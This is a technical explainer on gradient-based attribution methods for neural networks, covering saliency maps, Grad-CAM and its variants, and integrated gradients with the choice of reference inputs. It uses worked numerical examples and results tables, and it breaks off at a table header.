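# Gradient-based attribution: finding the input features and graph edges that drive a neural network's prediction

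## What an attribution score is and when it is causal

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", such a method gives each pixel a number, called an attribution, for its part in that label. The same procedure works on the words of a sentence, the connections of a graph or the components inside the network itself. Attributions for images are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. They can help catch a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

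Gradient-based methods are popular largely because they need little computation. One extra pass through the network scores every pixel at once, while testing 100,000 pixels one at a time takes 100,000 runs. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and people reading a heatmap usually want to know what would happen if a pixel were removed entirely. How well the gradient predicts the effect of removal depends on the network, the input, and how removal is defined.

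### Layers, target scores and the backward pass

A neural network is a function built in layers. With three layers, the standard form is

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of input features, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants (biases), and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during attribution.

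A classifier has one output per class, so the first step is to choose the number to explain, called the target score. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the probability of a class. Most later work uses the logit, which is the class's score before the scores are normalised into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for generating an image that maximises a class's score, but it also applies to attribution.

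The gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It is computed with the chain rule. Suppose unit j adds up its weighted inputs to get z and outputs φ(z). Its output changes with input i at a rate equal to the connecting weight times the slope of φ at z. Multiplying these rates along each path from an input to the target score, then adding the products over all paths, gives the gradient for that input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the gradient as this sum over paths in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

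A large network has too many paths to list, and the backward pass avoids listing them. A forward pass first records the value of every unit. The backward pass then starts at the target score with a derivative of 1 and works towards the input. At each unit, it adds up the derivatives from the next layer, each multiplied by its local rate. This gives every internal unit a derivative too, so the same pass can score both pixels and internal components. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs, so a path through an inactive ReLU contributes nothing.

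### Three architectures

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink these maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood (max-pooling). Convolution can be rearranged into matrix multiplication, so the formula above applies to it. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the derivative only to the position that held the largest value, as Simonyan and colleagues work out.

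A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps a list of numbers for each. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and between attention layers a small ordinary network processes each token separately. Attention therefore multiplies weights by information, and both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues state their sum over paths only for networks without such multiplications. The chain rule still gives the exact gradient of a transformer, but the transformer's function is curved, while a plain ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at bends.

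A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node collects numbers from its neighbours, sums or averages them, and passes the result through learned weights. An edge can enter the calculation as a number, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and then it has a gradient like any other input. These input-graph edges are connections in the data, whereas a computation edge carries the output of one component to another inside any type of neural network.

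### Saliency and input×gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Baehrens and colleagues used it to help chemists see which features of a compound made a model predict toxicity. The sign of each entry gave the direction in which the prediction would move, and its size gave the amount. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest among each pixel's three colour channels, and called the result a saliency map. They justified this by arguing that, close to a given image, the score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights.

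Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate extends the slope at the current value in a straight line to zero.

The gradient and input×gradient can rank features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Input×gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the total came from the first. A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, although people often read it as showing how much each input contributed to the output.

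### Changing the input and running the network again

The direct way to find out what a feature does is an intervention, which means changing the feature, running the network again and comparing the scores. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering portions of an image and recording the classifier's output.

A network needs a number in every input position, so removing a pixel means putting another number, the replacement value, in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual reference points, including zero, the average over the data, a value from another example and a blurred copy of the image. None of them is neutral. For example, zero is black in a raw image but the average colour after mean subtraction.

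Even in a network with one unit, a gradient score can differ from the effect of an intervention. Let y = ReLU(2a − b), with a = 3 and b = 1. Then y = 5, and the gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b. Input×gradient gives 6 for a and −1 for b. Read as predictions, these scores mean that setting a to zero should lower y by 6 and setting b to zero should raise it by 1.

| Intervention | Change in y estimated from the gradient | Measured change in y |
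|---|---|---|
| a from 3 to 0 | −6 | −5 |
| b from 1 to 0 | +1 | +1 |
| a from 3 to 2 | −2 | −2 |
| a and b both to 0 | −5 | −5 |

The estimate is exact for b but not for a. As a falls from 3, y falls by 2 per unit until a reaches 0.5, where 2a − b is zero and the ReLU switches off. y then stays at 0 as a falls the rest of the way to 0. The gradient at a = 3 does not reflect this change in slope, so the linear estimate gives y = −1, a value that a ReLU cannot output. If a is replaced with 2 instead of 0, the ReLU stays on and the same gradient gives the exact change in y.

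Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting a feature to zero equals the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. Input×gradient instead uses the slope at the feature's current value. In general, the two are certain to agree if the output is linear in the changed quantity over the whole change, even if the network is nonlinear elsewhere. Otherwise, they agree only if the differences from the starting slope happen to average to zero.

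The error can also be total. At a = 0.25 and b = 1 the ReLU is off and both gradients are zero, yet setting b to zero raises y from 0 to 0.5. (Flat regions like this one, known as saturation, are a main reason for methods that average gradients along a path from a reference input.)

In the last row of the table, removing a alone changes y by −5 and removing b alone changes it by +1. These effects add up to −4, but removing both changes y by −5, so no pair of scores can match the two separate effects and also sum to the joint effect. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the methods they compare, the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. We can therefore judge an attribution right or wrong only after stating the intervention, including how many things change together.

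The severity of this problem varies widely in practice. Ancona and colleagues zeroed random subsets of features and correlated the measured effects with the summed attributions. On a very shallow network for film reviews, the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every subset size. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

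*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input to a transformer by one standard deviation and found that the average effects correlated strongly with gradient attributions, more closely on linear data than on nonlinear data. The paper's explanation for the closer match is that the model learned the causal structure better. A simpler explanation is that a network fitted to linear data is probably close to linear itself, in which case gradients and the effects of interventions have to agree, whatever the network has learned about causes.

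The other result is about internal parts. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports scores for all 1,600 attention heads of a model from one backward pass. The replacement value is the average activation, so each score is the average minus the current activation, times the gradient. The paper also reports exact effects for 56 nominated heads, and their median correlation with the scores was 0.72. That is accurate enough for deciding which heads to test properly, but it doesn't show how accurate the scores are for the other heads. The code used to compute the correlation detached the scored activations from the rest of the computation at every layer, so an intact backward pass might give a different value.

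### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Nobody has an independent record of that process, so attribution research mostly judges faithfulness more narrowly, by how well attributions agree with the measured effects of interventions.

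People cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it marks the features the network used. A heatmap centred on the dog looks right because the viewer knows where the dog is, but the network may have used the grass. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its computation. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant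 will reoffend.

They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two ways to measure it: the correlation between attributions and intervention effects, and the average absolute difference between them. Scores that are exactly double the true effects have a perfect correlation but a large error. Correlation may be enough for picking out the ten most important words, but a claim that one word accounts for half of the score also requires the sizes to be right. Those sizes apply only to the replacement value used. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of fly vision, found that effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention the score was based on.

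An image with a grey square covering part of it is unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that the score may drop because the feature is missing or because removing it damaged the image. The measured effect is still accurate for the altered image, but it is less clear whether it also applies to the original.

### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Intervening on an input is a causal experiment on the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by distinguishing the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, and an experimenter can set them to any value without changing the object.

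An input that affects a model's output may not affect the real-world outcome the model predicts. Suppose a network forecasts rain from a barometer reading. Entering a lower reading changes the forecast, so the reading is a cause of the model's output, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call relevance to the model's output functional and relevance to the real-world outcome causal. They class saliency maps and integrated gradients as methods that target only functional relevance.

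Sarpong and Commey go further and describe all gradient-based methods as associational, and causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is a fair warning about the world, but it seems too strong as a description of the model, because functional relevance, as Raskutti and colleagues define it, depends only on the prediction function, not on the data distribution. In the ReLU example, the gradient with respect to a is 2 at a = 3 and b = 1, whether or not a and b are correlated in any data set.

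## Grad-CAM on a convolutional image classifier

The pixel gradients of a deep image classifier usually look like scattered specks, and the maps for two classes can look almost the same. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer and scores regions there. Its heatmaps are smooth and differ from class to class. Grad-CAM is based on class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with certain final layers.

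### Class activation mapping

The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of feature maps, in which each position corresponds roughly to a region of the image. Networks such as VGG-16 then pass these maps through several fully connected layers, which combine values from all positions and make it hard to trace how each region affects a class score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) kept this link traceable by replacing those layers with global average pooling, which averages each feature map, and a single linear layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages.

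Let Aₖ(i,j) be the value of feature map k at position (i,j), wₖ the weight of that map for the chosen class, and Z the number of positions. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Swapping the order of the sums gives

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

The grid M is the class activation map, and enlarging it to the size of the image gives the heatmap. The logit is the sum of M(i,j)/Z over all positions, so setting every feature map to zero at position (i,j) changes the logit by exactly −M(i,j)/Z. The method needs average pooling because otherwise a class has no single weight wₖ for each feature map.

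Many networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain them. Their rebuilt VGG network misclassified 33.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 31.2%. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, so they added two convolutional layers, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients where CAM uses class weights. The procedure has five steps.

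1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and record its feature maps Aₖ during a forward pass.
2. Choose a target score y, usually the logit of one class, and run the backward pass as far as the chosen layer. Every position in every feature map now has a gradient, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j).
3. Average the gradients of each map into one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
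5. Enlarge L to the size of the image. For VGG-16, L is a grid of 14 by 14 values.

Step 4 applies a ReLU because negative totals tend to mark regions that belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in an object localization test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They preferred the last convolutional layer because it responds to whole object parts while retaining their positions, and their heatmaps became worse at earlier layers. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that papers are inconsistent in their choice of layer, input size and threshold, which makes their results hard to compare.

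In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. The gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(i,j) is wₖ/Z at every position, so the average gradient αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Apart from the ReLU, the result is the class activation map divided by Z, and that constant disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

### What the original experiments measured

The main experiment in the 2016 paper was object localisation on ImageNet. For each predicted class, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. For the top-5 figures, the classifier had five guesses at the class.

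| Method on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, on a retrained network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM had a lower top-1 localisation error than CAM but a higher top-5 error. The top-1 lead seems to come from the classifier, since every misclassified image also counts as a localisation error and CAM's retrained network misclassified more images. Among correctly classified images, the figures imply that the box was wrong about 38% of the time for Grad-CAM and 36% for CAM. Grad-CAM's real advantage was locating objects about as well as CAM without changing the network.

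The human experiments tested Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that multiplies the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient. In one experiment, 43 online workers saw visualisations of images that contained two kinds of object and had to identify which kind each visualisation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. In another, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference for the better network was present without Grad-CAM.

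A heatmap can locate objects and help people guess a class without being faithful. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, ranked the regions by how much the score changed, and compared that ranking with the heatmap's. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods is fair as a comparison, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so a region's rank in the heatmap was a fairly poor guide to the effect of covering it.

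A heatmap can still point to a problem that other evidence then confirms. The same paper describes a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses, whose heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

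### When averaging the gradients misleads

If the gradients for a feature map differ between positions, one weight cannot represent them all. Suppose a 2×2 feature map is active only at the bottom right, with a value of 2, and the gradient is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 1. The map therefore adds 2 to the weighted sum at the bottom right, even though the gradient there is 0.

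| Position | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient × feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights the bottom right, where the gradient predicts that removing the activation would have no effect. If the rest of the network is linear, that prediction is exact, because the score is 4 times the top-left value plus a constant. The weight of 1 comes entirely from the gradient at the top left, where the feature map is zero.

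Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

This is input×gradient with the feature maps as the input. In the example it gives zero everywhere, as the last column shows.

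If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's map H shows how much each position contributes to the logit. The logit is then a sum of weights times feature-map values, plus a bias, and the gradient with respect to each feature-map value is its weight. H(i,j) is therefore the sum of the terms that position (i,j) adds to the logit, and setting all the feature maps to zero at that position changes the logit by exactly −H(i,j). With more layers after the convolutions, the gradient is only a local slope, so this result is no longer guaranteed.

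| End of the network | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Not available | No guarantee | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | Not available | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Exact" here refers to zeroing positions in the last convolutional layer, before the ReLU and up to a constant factor. On the networks in the first row, switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at that layer does not change the heatmap. To get different heatmaps, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling.

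Draelos and Carin report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations these networks used was 0 for all 20 object classes, while Grad-CAM's was never 0. HiResCAM's result follows from the proof, since the HiResCAM map is the correct answer for these networks. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were more plausible, even though they were less faithful. They overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet), and for most classes online workers judged their highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads its highlights beyond the regions the network used, and that the extra regions often happen to cover more of the object.

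The same error appears in a full-sized network. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 with the weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps to the next layer fixed at zero. It still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Grad-CAM highlighted objects at the bottom of the image even though they could not affect the output, because it computed each feature map's weight from the upper rows and applied it to the lower rows too. HiResCAM would give zero in those 9 rows because the gradient there is zero, although the general guarantee does not apply to this network, which has several fully connected layers.

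In their network, a position in the last layer corresponds only loosely to a patch of the image. The disconnected rows make up 64% of each feature map, but only the bottom 24% of the image has no influence on the output, because each value in the remaining rows depends on a wide area of pixels, including many that lie under the disconnected rows. Even if the score for a position in the feature maps is exact, it therefore does not apply exactly to the pixels beneath it in the heatmap.

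*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) evaluated Grad-CAM and a second explanation method on 90 trained versions of three architectures, and found the explanations more faithful on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt than on VGG16. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt normally pool before the final linear layer, which suits Grad-CAM and may partly explain the result. But the three architectures differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

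### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) identifies another problem with averaging the gradients. A feature that occupies a small area has a nonzero gradient at few positions, so its average is low and it appears faint in the heatmap. In a picture of two dogs, this can hide the smaller one. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients.

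To find the weights in that sum, the method assumes that the class score equals a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps, as in a CAM network, even when the network has a different ending. It also needs a score with usable second and third derivatives. A ReLU network's logit S has none, since it consists of flat pieces, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use exp(S). With g for the gradient of S at a position, the weight there becomes

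g² / (2g² + g³ ΣA) = 1 / (2 + g ΣA)

where ΣA is the sum of the feature map's values. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several errors in the derivation. The starting equation has many unknowns and infinitely many solutions, for example, and the derivation treats the weights as constants although they depend on the feature maps. They also computed the weights for 10,000 images on VGG16. Since g ΣA was usually small compared with 2, nearly all the weights were close to 1/2. In practice, then, Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out. It also still ends up with one number per feature map. In the 2×2 example that number is 0.4 instead of 1, and the highlight stays at the bottom right.

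The evidence on whether Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ is more faithful is mixed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how much confidence the network lost, with a smaller drop indicating a more faithful heatmap. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM. Two studies of small specialised networks found the reverse. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, reported drops of 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reported 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM.

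This measure favours wide heatmaps, because a heatmap that is bright everywhere leaves the image intact and scores a perfect 0%. Grad-CAM++ scored better in the original paper, where it covered more of each object, but Grad-CAM scored better in the sign-language study, where it covered the whole hand and Grad-CAM++ covered only the fingers. Grad-CAM also did better in that study when the researchers removed or restored pixels in order of their scores, a test that depends much less on heatmap width. So its lead on that network is probably real, but the confidence drops exaggerate it.

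### Noisy gradients and the cost of smoothing

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ change how Grad-CAM combines the feature maps, but both keep its coarse grid. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, ICCV 2025) examines what an explanation loses by being coarse. It begins with why pixel gradients look noisy.

Their answer is that the graininess comes from the network. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and a network built from many ReLUs can change its output sharply in response to very fine detail. They argue mathematically that, when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, such sharp changes show up as fine-grained variation across the gradient image. To measure this, they break the heatmap down into waves, from broad to fine, and compute the expected frequency

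EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power at frequency ω. A grainy heatmap has a high EF.

An experiment tested the idea by replacing ReLU with a rounded version, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. In otherwise identical networks, EF rose with β on four image data sets. On a small convolutional network, the plain gradient had an EF of 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9 (in the paper's scaled units). The proof relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks, but the experiment directly supports its conclusion. However, the smoother networks were less accurate when training ran to the end.

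Most people smooth the explanation and leave the network f unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a smoothed heatmap as the gradient of a smoother surrogate function, f̃. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of f and f̃, summed over the data. Since f̃ is usually unknown, they estimate the gap by the difference between a method's EF and the plain gradient's. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a gap of 0.130, and none of the five other methods exceeded 0.031. On the small ReLU network, its gap was 0.097, just below the 0.104 of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM also had the largest gap on a vision transformer.

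They describe this gap as a loss of faithfulness, but it does not measure how well a heatmap predicts the effects of interventions. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even when it badly predicts the effect of removing a pixel. The estimate also cannot detect a highlight in the wrong place, because sliding a heatmap sideways hardly changes its EF. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to position as an advantage.

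ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so at the last convolutional layer Grad-CAM gives the exact effect of zeroing each position, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. Yet Grad-CAM's gap on ResNet-50 was more than four times that of any other method. The smoothing discards information about how the score responds to individual pixels. This loss is serious if the network relies on a thin line or a few pixels, because a heatmap made from a grid of at most 14 by 14 values cannot show them.

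## Integrated gradients and the choice of reference input

Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, but it computes them all at the original image. At a single input, the gradient can be zero even for a feature that the prediction depends on. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs, starting from a reference input such as a black image and ending at the actual input. Its attributions therefore depend on the reference as well as on the network.

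### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, and so is input×gradient, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The function has saturated, meaning it no longer responds to a feature that has already had its effect. An image classifier may also saturate once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "dog", so that slightly more of any one cue doesn't raise the score.

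### Averaging the gradient along a path

The total change in a function is the integral of its slope, so adding up slopes on the way to x = 2 recovers the change that the slope at x = 2 misses. With many features, start at a reference input x′ and move to x in a straight line. At stage α, which runs from 0 to 1, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so by the chain rule it contributes (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ to the rate at which the output changes. Integrating this contribution over the path gives the feature's attribution:

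IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Summed over all features, these attributions equal f(x) − f(x′).

In the saturated example with reference 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. With reference 1, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the attribution is 0. Both attributions are correct, since the output at 2 is 1 higher than at 0 and the same as at 1.

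Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. If the software sets the slope at the bend to 0, the sum in the example with reference 0 is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Comparing the total attribution with f(x) − f(x′) shows whether m is large enough.

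The same integral works for edges in an input graph, for computation edges inside a network and along the arrows of a causal graph.

### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method using axioms, which are properties they said any attribution should have. They took this approach because they could not find an experiment that distinguished an attribution method's errors from a network's odd behaviour on altered images.

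| Axiom | Requirement | Methods that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Gradient, guided backpropagation |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient, input×gradient |

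Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the reference, that feature has to receive the whole change in output.

DeepLIFT shows how a method can satisfy completeness and still depend on the implementation. In place of each slope in the backward pass, it uses the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. Consider two networks from the same paper:

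- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, that output is 1. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives the same values for the upper network but 2 and −1 for the lower one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that attributions could otherwise carry information about the architecture. However, the axiom doesn't make a method equally faithful on every architecture, since a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same images will almost never compute the same function.

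An axiom also supports the choice of a straight line. If two features play identical roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the reference, they should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Averaging over several paths can also guarantee it, but may give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with reference zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two orders in which the features can change gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

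### Completeness and the removal of one feature

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so a single attribution may not equal the change in output when its feature is set to the reference value. For f = ab with a = 2, b = 3 and a reference of zero, the gradient for a is the current value of b, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. The attribution for a is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for b averages 1, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions sum to the output of 6, but setting either input to zero lowers the output by the full 6.

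| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Input×gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Measured drop when one input is removed alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Measured drop when both are removed | – | – | 6 |

For the product ab, input×gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing either input alone, because ab is linear in each input while the other stays fixed. However, its two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both. The integrated gradients scores add up to the correct joint effect, but neither score matches the effect of removing that input alone. Products like this are common in the attention layers of transformers.

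Integrated gradients therefore replaces every feature at once, and each feature's attribution is the part of the output change that accumulates through that feature while all of them move together. That part depends on the path. If a rises to 2 before b starts to move, a gets 0 and b gets 6. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, note that the path doesn't matter when the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Each attribution then also equals the effect of replacing that feature alone.

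### Black, blurred, data-drawn and random references

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that has a score near zero and contains no signal, usually a black image for image models. A near-zero score is not enough because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could also score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that reference would partly describe the microscope.

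With a black reference, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. Kavak and Wachinger saw this in pictures with dark objects such as a ski mask. A reference of zeros is also a problem because zero does not always represent black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes adding a constant to all pixel values and adjusting the network's biases so that the outputs stay the same. This shift changed the attributions for a zero-vector reference but not for a black-image reference.

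A blurred copy of the input, used as the reference, keeps the input's broad areas of colour, so the attributions explain only what the finer detail added to the prediction. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18, in which changing only the reference raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.156 with a zero reference to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The score is higher when removing a heatmap's top pixels lowers the prediction quickly and putting them back restores it quickly.

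Expected gradients avoids picking a single image by averaging over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw a reference x′ from the data and a random stage α between 0 and 1, and average over both:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

Software libraries offer a version of expected gradients called GradientSHAP. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. In the saturated example, if half the data have x = 0 and half have x = 1, the attribution at x = 2 is 1/2, halfway between the two answers above. Erion and colleagues report that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Most of the margins were small, and all 18 benchmarks were variants of one test on the same synthetic data, so the results are weaker evidence than 17 independent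 wins would be.

A reference can also be pure noise. Kavak and Wachinger compared references on three image data sets, each with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table's last column gives the correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of pixels and the measured effects of replacing those pixels.

| Reference | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Correlation with measured effects |
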